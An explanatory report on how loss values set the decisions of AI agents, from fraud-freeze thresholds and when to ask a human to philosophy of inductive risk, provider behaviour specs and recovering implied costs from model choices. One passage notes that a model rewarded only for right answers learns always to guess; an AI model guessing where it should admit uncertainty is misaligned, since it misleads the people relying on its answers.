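# Who sets the costs of error for AI agents: eliciting and contesting loss values

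## How a loss value decides what an agent does

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It may move money, edit code, answer customers or steer a robot. Because it works from incomplete information, it will sometimes act when it shouldn't and sometimes fail to act when action is needed. These two mistakes are rarely equally bad. A loss value is a number representing how bad a particular outcome is, and an agent's loss values largely determine which mistake it makes more often.

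Sometimes a person writes loss values down, but more often they are implicit in a setting, an instruction or the way the model learned. Several parties have a stake in them. The provider trains and supplies the model. The deployer is the organisation that configures the agent and puts it to work. Affected people bear the consequences of the agent's decisions, whether or not they use it. Most arguments about who should set loss values depend on the theory of how those values determine actions, which is much older than AI agents and can be explained in a page.

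### From two costs to a threshold

Each pair of action and state has a loss value, where a state is a fact that affects the outcome and that the agent does not know for certain. The expected loss of an action is the average of its loss values over the possible states, weighted by each state's probability. The rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave machine learning its usual statement of this rule, in which a table lists the loss, called a cost, for every combination of prediction and truth, and the choice minimises expected cost given the evidence.

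For example, a bank might use an agent that watches outgoing payments and can freeze an account on suspicion of fraud. Freezing an honest customer's account is a false alarm (a false positive), and its cost to the bank, c_FP, is 5 dollars in staff time and goodwill. Letting a fraud through is a miss (a false negative), and its cost to the bank, c_FN, is 80 dollars. Correct decisions cost nothing. The probability that a payment is fraudulent is p.

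Freezing goes wrong only if the customer is honest, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting the payment go goes wrong only if it is a fraud, so its expected loss is p × c_FN. Freezing is at least as good when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. For the bank it is 5 / 85, or about 5.9 percent.

The threshold is low because a missed fraud costs the bank 16 times as much as a false alarm. If 1,000 payments each carry a 6 percent chance of fraud, letting them all go means 60 frauds at 80 dollars each, or 4,800 dollars. Freezing them all means 940 false alarms at 5 dollars each, or 4,700 dollars. Freezing them therefore saves the bank 100 dollars, but it holds up 940 legitimate payments to stop 60 frauds. The 80 and 5 dollar figures cover only the bank's own costs, and adding what a freeze costs the customer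 would raise the threshold.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the agent's decision. SLDS LMU, a machine-learning teaching group in Munich, explains in its lecture slides that multiplying every cost by the same positive constant changes no decision. The bank's cost ratio, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, is 16, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 16), or about 5.9 percent. If the bank put the cost of a miss at 20 dollars and kept the cost of a false alarm the same, the agent would not freeze until the probability of fraud reached 20 percent. At 800 dollars, it would freeze at about 0.6 percent. The agent would behave differently even if the fraud model, the customers and the evidence stayed the same.

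### When the agent can ask

Most agents have a third option, which is to find out more. Suppose the bank's agent can message the customer to ask whether the payment is genuine. Asking costs 2 dollars, and the answer always settles the matter.

| Action | Loss if fraudulent | Loss if honest | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the payment go | 80 | 0 | 80p |
| Ask the customer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Freeze the account | 0 | 5 | 5(1 − p) |

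Letting the payment go has a lower expected loss than asking when 80p is less than 2, which means p is below 2.5 percent. Freezing has a lower expected loss than asking when 5(1 − p) is less than 2, which means p is above 60 percent. Between those points the agent asks. The old threshold of 5.9 percent falls within this range, so many customers whose accounts the two-action agent would have frozen now get a message instead. This happens because asking costs only 2 dollars. At 5.9 percent, freezing and letting go each have an expected loss of about 4.71 dollars, so a question that cost more than that would never be worth asking.

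Doctors have used the same scheme for decades. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises a model that Pauker and colleagues described in 1980, in which a doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below a test threshold, treats without further investigation if it is above a treatment threshold, and tests in between. Vatsa and Eiers (2026) applied the scheme to software in *Bellman Language Models*. When an automated test fails at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, the cause may be a real fault in a recent change or a test that sometimes fails without one. They count dismissing a real fault as two wasted developer-hours, withdrawing a sound change as one, and passing the case to a person as fifteen minutes either way. Once further reruns are no longer worthwhile, the agent should dismiss the failure if the chance of a real fault is below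 12.5 percent, withdraw the change if it is above 75 percent, and pass the case to a person in between.

A person's answer does not always resolve an agent's uncertainty. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) accounts for this in a calculation for a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task, for instance by dropping an object. The robot can act on its own diagnosis of the cause or ask a person one question first. Losses are measured in units of one retry. A correct repair has a loss of 1, and a wrong repair adds 10 to that because the robot has to undo it and start again. Asking a question has a loss of 3. The person gives the right cause 80 percent of the time, a useless answer 15 percent and a wrong cause 5 percent.

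Here p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. The expected loss is 11 − 10p if the robot acts alone and 6 − 1.5p if it asks. The loss from asking still depends slightly on p because the robot falls back on its own diagnosis when the answer is useless. The two losses are equal at p ≈ 0.588, so the robot should ask below that value and act above it. A robot that is right 40 percent of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 from acting and 5.4 from asking, so it should ask. At 80 percent, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should make the repair without asking.

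Pathak and Krishna then varied the loss assigned to asking a human a question. When that loss is 1, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than a 0.82 chance of being right. The cut-off falls to 0.59 at a loss of 3 and to 0.24 at 6. By the formula, it reaches zero at 8, so at 10 the robot should never ask, however poor its diagnosis. If someone sets the loss for asking high enough, a robot with almost no information about why it failed will therefore act without help, and this will be correct according to its loss values. The six language models in the experiment did not follow the calculation and largely ignored the loss for asking.

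The cost of asking a question has several parts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human, and counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to each unfinished task separately. It shows that no ranking of questions computed one agent at a time is optimal, because one agent's question delays another's. The bank's cost of 2 dollars per question would therefore rise on a day when every agent needed the same customer-service team. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) measures the burden on the user as the amount of task reward they would give up to avoid one unit of demand on their attention, and also caps the number of questions.

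These calculations take the probability as given, but agents' estimates of it can be unreliable. In the robot experiment, one model gave a confidence of 50 on every failed grasp and another gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on how far the run had gone. Pathak and Krishna therefore used each model's measured accuracy for p. The harm from a bad estimate also depends on whether the error crosses a decision threshold. In the Mozilla case, an estimate of 0.3 instead of 0.5 changes nothing, but an estimate of 0.8 instead of 0.7 causes the agent to withdraw a change that a person should have looked at.

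### Where the numbers sit in a working agent

The most visible place is an explicit cost table. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, put one in front of a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. Before each action a gate estimates the probability that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible to carry out or unsafe, and then picks the response with the lowest expected loss from this table:

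| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The loss values determine every threshold. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, executing has a lower expected loss than asking when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95 percent. If the only doubt is whether it is clear or ambiguous, that probability only has to exceed 5/6, or about 83 percent. Derner describes the values as a preference of the operator and does not claim to have measured them. Because the values are explicit, an operator who disagrees can see which ones to dispute.

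A cost table also needs a unit, which determines what counts as a loss. Vatsa and Eiers leave the choice of unit to whoever deploys the agent. Their telephone-support agent minimises the customer's turns in the conversation, their test-failure agent minimises dollars, and their coding agent minimises the text-processing bill. An agent that minimised only customer turns would have an incentive to hang up early. To prevent this, they let the agent close a case only when the customer reports the problem fixed, and hand over to a human only where written policy provides for it.

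Many systems store a threshold but no table of loss values. The threshold can be derived from stated losses. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, has a tool that tunes a classifier's threshold to given gains and costs, and Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* applies this to credit-card fraud. But a deployer can also pick a threshold because it sounds prudent, and that choice still implies a ratio of costs. With a threshold t, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm is (1 − t) / t. The rule "Freeze only when 90 percent sure" therefore treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, while "Freeze when fraud is more likely than not" treats the two as equally bad. These are implied loss values, the numbers that best explain a system's choices whether or not anyone stated them, and the person who set the threshold may be surprised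 by them.

Escalation rules, which send a case to a human or to a stronger model, imply loss values in the same way. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for a junior agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. When no costly work remains, the junior should escalate if its belief that it is right falls below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's reliability, γ the cost of escalating and L the cost of an error. If the senior is right 95 percent of the time and escalating costs 2, the cut-off is 0.85 for an error cost of 20 and 0.94 for an error cost of 200. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which runs customer-service agents under escalation rules whose thresholds it can adjust when staff are short. A manager who makes that adjustment has raised the cost assigned to escalating or lowered the cost assigned to an error, probably without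 thinking of it in those terms.

A prompt instruction such as "Do not bother the user unless necessary" implies something about the relative cost of questions and mistakes, but nobody can extract a ratio from it. A deployer can also paste the cost table into the prompt and tell the model to minimise expected loss. Derner tried this with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. On household instructions, the average loss per instruction was 0.83 when the prompt only asked for a decision, 0.57 when it included the costs, and 0.28 when the gate did the calculation outside the model. The comparison somewhat favours the gate, because Derner had fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions while the prompts included no labelled examples, and it needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one. In two unfamiliar robot domains and on an outside benchmark, the gate beat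 the prompt with costs by a statistically significant margin in only two of the six model set-ups each time.

Loss values are least visible when they are set in training. Suppose a provider rewards a model with one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The model's best policy is then always to guess. A deployer who builds an agent on the model may well inherit this loss value without having chosen it.

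### Two meanings of "loss"

Machine learning also uses the word "loss" for the quantity minimised in training, which measures how badly a model's output fits its training data. For a language model learning to predict text, this training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A deployment loss value assigns a cost to the consequences of an agent's action once the agent is in use, such as a frozen account or an injured bystander. Training loss doesn't include these costs, so a low training loss is no evidence that 80 dollars is the right cost to assign to a missed fraud.

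Derner's gate estimates probabilities separately from the cost table. The part that estimates them learns from labelled instructions by maximum likelihood, a method that rewards accurate probabilities, and the gate uses the table only when it makes a decision. An operator who decides that executing an unsafe instruction should count five times as much as it does in the table can therefore change the 20 to 100 without retraining anything. The required probability that an instruction is clear rather than unsafe then rises from about 95 to about 99 percent. The gate still refuses the same range of cases, so the extra caution leads it to ask more questions.

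The separation no longer holds when a deployment preference becomes part of the model itself. This can happen when a provider weights some training errors more heavily than others, or rewards a model for the consequences of whole sequences of actions. Changing the preference afterwards requires more training or an added layer that counteracts it.

### Fixed numbers, or estimates to revise

So far each cost has been a constant. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose treating costs as uncertain too. Their paper, *Position*, argues that the control of AI agents should be "Bayes-consistent". They keep the language model unchanged as a predictor and put a separate controller above it. The controller assigns probabilities to whatever matters to the task, such as whether code will pass its tests, and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. It chooses the action with the highest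 expected utility (the lowest expected loss, with the sign reversed). It calls another tool or asks another question only when the expected improvement outweighs the cost of doing so. The costs in this calculation, including penalties for things like privacy risk, would have their own probability distributions where appropriate, and feedback would revise them.

If the bank thinks a missed fraud is equally likely to cost 40 or 120 dollars, and the cost is unrelated to the chance of fraud, the average is 80 dollars and the threshold for a single decision is still 5.9 percent. If later cases reveal that the true cost is 120 dollars, the threshold should drop to 4 percent, and if it is 40 dollars, the threshold should rise to about 11 percent. A constant fixed at launch would not allow either adjustment. Learning the cost from later cases makes the source of the feedback very important, because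 the controller would learn from refund claims what fraud costs the bank but not what a freeze costs a customer.

Papamarkou and colleagues would give users simple controls, such as a confidence threshold or a cost scale, and hide the Bayesian calculations. A cost scale would affect decisions only if it changed some costs relative to others, since scaling all of them equally changes no decision. They also recommend that systems log beliefs and decisions for later inspection, and they acknowledge the concern that reporting a few probabilities might obscure more than it explains.

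Papamarkou and colleagues argue that hand-written workflows become hard to design as tasks lengthen, stakes rise and tools multiply, because uncertainty accumulates and the trade-offs between costs get sharper. They are responding to the objection that agents don't need an explicit probability model. Critics who hold this view point out that language models already plan, code and reason, and that developers already run agents on prompts and fixed workflows. They see little evidence that the lack of such a model holds these agents back, particularly on short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that these methods work and call them the current default. They also acknowledge a weakness in their own approach. The controller has to translate free-form text from a model into evidence of a definite strength, and it can become badly overconfident if several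 tools share the same blind spot.

Even a fixed workflow has implicit loss values. The rule "Always run the full tests before submitting" implies that running the tests is a small loss compared with a failure. The two camps disagree about whether to write these loss values down and compute with them.

In *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, some of the same researchers (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) compared two Bayesian controllers with eight simpler policies, using six code-writing models on nine benchmarks. A correct solution was worth 100 units, and the cost of a full check varied. Which policy did best depended mostly on that cost. When a full check cost less than about a tenth of the reward, checking everything was best. When it cost between a tenth and the whole of the reward, running the quick public tests first, and the full check only if they passed, usually did as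 well as the Bayesian controllers or slightly better. The Bayesian controllers did best when a full check cost at least as much as a correct solution was worth and the cheaper signals were informative but unreliable.

That result partly supports each side, and it suggests that a deployer needs at least a rough idea of the costs even to decide whether a careful calculation is worth doing. The experiment did not test the more unusual half of the proposal. Its costs were mostly waiting times, which a clock can measure, the value of a correct solution was a convenient round number, and neither the costs nor the value changed in response to feedback.

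## Why the number is a value judgement, and who makes it

The bank in the fraud example set the cost of a missed fraud at 80 dollars and the cost of a wrongly frozen account at 5. It can work out from its records how often each mistake happens and what it costs in refunds and staff time, but not how much an honest customer's wasted afternoon should count, if at all. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have argued over whether anyone who draws a conclusion from uncertain evidence has to make this kind of value judgement. Their dispute helps to separate the technical parts of an agent's design from the parts that need someone with the authority to decide what matters.

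### The argument from inductive risk

The classic statement comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

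Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. We demand a great deal of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, and much less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

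Rudner's "strong enough" is a threshold like the bank's. If releasing a poisonous batch of a drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the manufacturer should release a batch only if the probability that it is safe is at least 99.9 percent. If shipping defective buckles is four times as bad as scrapping sound ones, an 80 percent probability that the buckles are sound is enough.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". He insisted that value judgements are never evidence. Wanting a drug to be safe doesn't make it more likely to be safe, but how bad an error would be does affect how much evidence to ask for.

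Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to the earlier stages of research, where scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. One of its examples is the testing of dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, on laboratory animals. Some animals develop cancer without any exposure, so researchers need a rule for how large the difference between exposed and unexposed animals must be before they attribute it to the chemical. A stricter rule produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Reducing both requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals. A false alarm may lead to needless regulation and a miss may lead to more cancer, so choosing the rule means weighing these harms against each other, even if the researcher accepts the default in a statistics package.

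Some philosophers reject the argument. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, hold that scientific thresholds aren't arbitrary just because evidence is fallible. They say a significance level only helps researchers decide whether an experiment has detected a real difference, and scientists accept a theory through many further checks. They think social values would make things worse, because evidence can't settle disagreements about such values and because relying on them encourages wishful thinking. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply to a different critic. They concede that some versions of the argument fail, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

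Much of this disagreement is about whether science can keep its standards separate from practical stakes. Uygun Tunç and Tunç defend science partly by distinguishing evidence sufficient for a scientific conclusion from evidence sufficient for a practical decision. Even if they are right about science, an agent that freezes accounts makes practical decisions, so its threshold still depends on how bad each error is.

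### The same argument in machine learning

*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) applies the argument to models that sort cases into two groups. A bank trains a model on past borrowers to decide which loan applications to accept. The bank can err by turning down an applicant who would have repaid or by lending to one who won't. If it values risk-taking over security, it will assign a higher cost to losing the good customer, and if it values security more, it will assign a higher cost to making the bad loan. Training on the same records with different costs produces different models. The records cannot determine which costs are right, so someone has to choose them.

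The choice comes up again when the bank or anyone else evaluates a finished model. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a model that declares everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate but useless. If one model finds more of the cancers and another raises fewer false alarms, choosing between them requires a cost ratio. Karaca leaves one step free of social values, which is measuring how well a model's predictions match the known answers in a test set. Whether that match is good enough for the intended use depends on the costs.

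Karaca wants modellers to take the costs from the model's intended users, according to how much risk those users can bear. In the loan example, the user is the bank. An applicant who would have repaid but gets turned down isn't a user in this sense, so the bank decides whether to count the cost of being refused.

This gap is more troubling in criminal justice, where the defendant is far from being the software's "intended user". *On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) examines software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, and *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, an influential court decision about the use of such proprietary software in sentencing. A false alarm could mean a harsher sentence for someone who would not have reoffended, while a miss could mean another victim. Biddle argues that machine-learning systems are as value-laden as human decision-making in this respect,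 because people have to settle trade-offs when they design them. Biddle also argues that the consequences sometimes fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability and decision, accepted that Rudner's conclusion followed from the premises but disputed the first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to the people who will act on it.

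Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe will therefore give one of them the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would wrongly deny the monkey the vaccine. In Jeffrey's view, the scientist can either report the probability to both the doctor and the vet and let each apply their own costs of error, or make a separate decision for each case.

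The same thing happens with fraud. Suppose two banks use the same model, which gives a payment a 4 percent chance of being fraudulent. One bank treats a miss as 16 times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is 5.9 percent and it lets the payment through. The other serves retired people who would struggle to recover from a theft, and it treats a miss as 49 times as bad. Its threshold is 2 percent, so it freezes the account. A model that returned only "fraud" or "not fraud" would be wrong for one of these banks.

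Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that to report that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, for example, is to accept the hypothesis that its probability is 0.9, so the same argument applies to that hypothesis too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that second hypothesis either, but counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for the view. Jeffrey also admitted that the proposal looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

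Douglas objects on more practical grounds that the people who receive a scientist's probability never see many of the judgements behind it, such as which data to discard, and so cannot apply their own loss values to them. Scientists also have authority, and others will act on what they report. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, similarly concludes that scientists who advise governments can't, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements when they communicate their results.

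An AI agent can't follow Jeffrey's proposal and stop at reporting probabilities, because its job is to act. Jeffrey compared betting on whether the ice on a lake will hold with skating on it. A bettor can propose a stake that matches their confidence, but a skater can't scale down the consequences of falling through. An agent that is about to send a payment is in the skater's position. It can ask first if asking isn't too burdensome, but eventually it must either send the money or not, and that choice depends on some set of loss values.

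Jeffrey's division of labour can still exist inside the agent. Derner's robot gate, for example, keeps its cost table separate from its probability estimates. The agent as a whole isn't value-free, but people can find and change its values.

Douglas's objection is harder to answer. An agent that investigates a suspicious payment chooses which records to open, when to stop looking and what to leave out of its summary. Each choice can be mistaken and implies some view of how much the mistake would matter, but none appears in the cost table. If the agent dismisses a document as irrelevant, the case's reviewer may never learn it existed. The division also requires usable probabilities, which an agent's stated confidence often fails to provide. Jeffrey's reply therefore works best for agents that make one well-defined decision many times, such as whether to freeze an account, and much less well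 for agents that do long, varied tasks.

### Training on the costs, or applying them afterwards

Jeffrey wanted to separate probabilities from costs so that different people could use the same probabilities. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the separation can also produce better predictions. The paper tests a common practice in machine learning. When one kind of error is worse than another, engineers often build the difference into training, expecting the model to learn what matters most to the people who will use it. For example, if missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they make each pneumonia case count 99 times as much in the quantity that training minimises.

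The alternative is to train the model without these weights and adjust its predictions afterwards. For a yes-or-no question, if the model gives pneumonia a probability q and the weight is w, the adjusted prediction is

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

A weight of 99 turns a probability of 1 percent into 50 percent. Diagnosing pneumonia when the adjusted figure exceeds 50 percent is therefore the same as diagnosing it when the original probability exceeds 1 percent, which is the threshold the formula gives for a cost ratio of 99.

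Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on diagnosing chest X-rays with a deep neural network and on recognising everyday images with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Each time, they gave one class, such as pneumonia or cats, 99 times the weight of any other. They trained each version five times and scored both methods on the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to minimise, and on the final classifications, again giving the chosen class 99 times the weight.

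| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, trained on costs | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Improvement in final classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0.00% |
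| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss than weighted training every time. In every row except infiltration, the worst run with adjustment also beat the best run of weighted training. The effect on final classifications was smaller, because a better probability often leads to the same choice. For cats, both losses were tiny, and the 27.3 percent improvement hardly changed the classifications. Only the improvement for pneumonia might matter to a patient.

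Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two jobs in training, learning to tell cases apart and choosing an answer given what has been learned. Weights of 99 to 1 give the right incentive for choosing but weaken the incentive for learning. If the true probability of pneumonia is 10 percent, the best weighted prediction is already about 92 percent, and if the true probability is 50 percent, it is 99 percent. The model can do fairly well by predicting pneumonia almost everywhere, and it gains little from learning to distinguish a 10 percent case from a 50 percent one. If all the weight were on pneumonia, the best policy would be to predict it for everybody, and there would be nothing to learn. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't help, since engineers would compensate by making each training step smaller.

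The costs still have to be applied at some stage, because weighted training did much better than unweighted training with no later adjustment. Autor and colleagues also acknowledge that weighting might help where the early stages of learning are very easy, because it strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Elkan guessed in 2001 that it might make little difference whether costs were applied in training or in the decision, but here applying them in training gave worse results.

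In the experiment, building a good predictor from X-rays did not require knowing the loss values in advance. This removes one reason for leaving those values to whoever trains the model. One hospital could apply a ratio of 99 and another a ratio of 20 to the same predictions, and either could later change its ratio without retraining the model. A medical board or a patients' group could also contest the ratio without any change to the model.

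It's less clear how far this extends to agents built on language models. Autor and colleagues studied classification and left out systems that take a sequence of actions. When a provider has trained an agent by rewarding whole sequences, the costs of error are already part of the model, and the deployer usually has no probabilities to adjust. For different parties to handle prediction and valuation, providers would have to expose reliable probabilities for the decisions that matter, and for most agents they don't.

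### Providers set the defaults

In practice, providers make the earliest and broadest choices. Some publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these are the closest thing to a public statement of a general-purpose model's loss values.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that excessive caution has real downsides and that an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe. Anthropic wants Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given request and to choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others, because the requests are so dangerous. It can fulfil others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large.

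These examples imply cost ratios between a miss, which is helping someone who goes on to do harm, and a false alarm, which is refusing someone honest. If refusing is right when one sender in a thousand is dangerous, a miss must be at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. At one in a million, it must be at least 999,999 times as bad. If helping is right when most senders mean harm, a miss must be less bad than a false alarm. The constitution covers ratios from below one to about a million, and Claude has to judge where a given request falls. Anthropic also lists a few things that Claude must never do whatever the benefit, and no ratio applies to these.

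OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI aims to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible, and sets some rules against serious harm, which neither developers nor users can override. When a request is ambiguous, the usual default is for the model to go ahead and state its assumptions, unless a wrong assumption would be too costly. This is the same choice between acting and asking as in the bank example, but OpenAI gives no numbers for how costly is too costly.

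Both companies rank who can change an agent's behaviour. The provider sets fixed limits, a deployer can change many defaults within those limits, and a user can change whatever the deployer leaves open. For example, a deployer can make an agent more cautious about refunds or more forthcoming about medicines, but can't remove the provider's absolute prohibitions. Both companies have also consulted members of the public, though each company decides what goes into its own document. A model's behaviour may not match the document, because the model learns its trade-offs in training and nobody enters them as numbers.

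### Deployers choose the costs of their own business

A deployer knows things that the provider doesn't, such as what a refund costs and how quickly customers leave, but it still has to turn this knowledge into loss values. Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, describe how Amazon might do this when deciding, after an experiment, whether to launch or withdraw a change to its supply chain, such as a new rule for buying stock. No AI agent is involved, but the problem is the same. A change may raise revenue but require more investment or slow deliveries, so a decision rule must specify how much of one is worth how much of another.

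They discuss three sources for these trade-offs, the simplest of which is business judgement. A manager might believe that an extra dollar of revenue in North America is worth 100 dollars of investment, and every proposed change in the region would then have to meet the same standard. But a business has many managers, and they disagree. Writing the trade-off down makes the disagreement visible but doesn't resolve it.

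A company can also infer its trade-offs from past decisions. Each decision rules out some loss values, and the values that remain represent what the company has collectively preferred. Suppose the bank's staff once froze an account when the chance of fraud was 8 percent and let a payment go when it was 5 percent. Their threshold must lie between 5 and 8 percent, so their cost ratio lies between 11.5 and 19. If a colleague also froze an account at 4 percent, no single ratio would fit all three decisions, and the method would return nothing. Ng and Imbens acknowledge this problem, and also a worse one: a company whose past decisions were bad will keep making them. For example, an agent that copies staff who never considered what a freeze does to customers will ignore those effects too.

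The remaining option is to predict the trade-off from economic data. Amazon could estimate how much revenue it gains when more products are available for two-day delivery, and use that figure as the value of fast delivery. Ng and Imbens call this objective and data-driven, but they note that its quality depends on the predictive model, whose accuracy often nobody can check. The method also measures what fast delivery earns Amazon instead of what it is worth to customers, and the two can differ, especially where customers have no alternative.

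Sometimes the exact trade-off doesn't matter. In one of Amazon's experiments, the change made both measures worse, so withdrawing it was right under any reasonable weighting. In another, the answer depended on how much Amazon was willing to invest for each unit of improvement in customer experience, and it did not know what that improvement was worth. Ng and Imbens plotted the recommended decision across a range of values, so managers can see whether their disagreement would change the outcome before they spend time on it. A deployer could do the same for an agent's threshold. If every plausible cost ratio for the bank lay between 10 and 25, the threshold would lie between about 4 and 9 percent, and only payments in that band would be worth arguing about.

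### Users choose through settings

Users set loss values too, usually without seeing a number. A user who lets a coding agent run commands without asking for approval has decided that interruptions are worse than the occasional damaging command. If the agent works only on that user's files, the user also bears most of the consequences.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver remains responsible for the car. The driver can choose among several profiles, including Chill, one of the gentler ones, and Hurry, one of the more assertive. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry. A driver who selects it accepts more risk to save time, which in this report's terms means lowering the loss value of a collision relative to that of a delay.

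The driver arrives sooner but shares the risk with passengers, cyclists and people in other cars, who have no part in the choice and may not know about it. Tesla decides which profiles to offer, so the choice is also partly Tesla's. Soon after the release of the Mad Max profile, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked Tesla for information about it and stressed that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic laws.

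## Trade-offs that language models make without being told

Providers, deployers and users leave most trade-offs unspecified. If a bank connects a language model to its payment system and doesn't state what a wrongly frozen account costs, the agent will still freeze some accounts and leave others alone. Those decisions imply loss values that nobody at the bank or the provider chose.

Asking an agent what ratio it uses is unreliable, because models' answers are a poor guide to their behaviour. The alternative is to infer the ratio from what the agent does, as economists infer people's preferences from their purchases.

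### Recovering loss values from choices

Inferring an agent's loss values requires knowing what it believed as well as what it did. Freezing an account implies that the agent considers missing a fraud much worse than freezing a legitimate account if it put the chance of fraud at 5 percent, but not if it put the chance at 50 percent.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, built a procedure around this point, using medical diagnosis as the test case:

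1. Describe a patient to the model and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition.
2. In a separate conversation, give the same description and ask for a decision. The model can diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.
3. Repeat this for many patients, then find the costs that make the observed decisions most likely, given the stated probabilities.

The last step uses a discrete-choice model, a statistical tool that economists also use to study choices such as whether commuters take the bus or drive. It has three unknown costs: c_FP for a false alarm, c_FN for a miss and c_defer for deferring. The expected losses of diagnosing a condition and ruling it out follow the same formulas as those of freezing an account and letting a payment go, and deferring always has a loss of c_defer. Real decisions are somewhat erratic, so the discrete-choice model doesn't assume that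 the agent always picks the lowest expected loss. It gives each action a probability,

P(action) = exp(−L / β) / (the sum of exp(−L / β) over all the actions),

where L is the action's expected loss and β measures how erratic the choices are. Actions with lower expected losses are more likely, and a small β makes the agent pick the best one almost every time.

This formula also shows why the method can recover only ratios of costs. Suppose an agent can only diagnose or rule out, with c_FP = 1, c_FN = 4 and β = 1. At p = 0.2 both actions have an expected loss of 0.8, so the agent picks each half of the time. At p = 0.3 the losses are 0.7 for diagnosing and 1.2 for ruling out, and it diagnoses about 62 percent of the time. If both costs and β are multiplied by ten, every L / β stays the same, and so does the agent's behaviour. No amount of data can therefore distinguish high costs and erratic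 choices from low costs and steady ones. The ratio of 4 can be recovered because it determines the probability above which the agent becomes more likely to diagnose than rule out. Yamin and colleagues set β to 1 and report c_FN / c_FP and c_defer / c_FP. This loses little, since only the ratios affect which action has the lowest expected loss.

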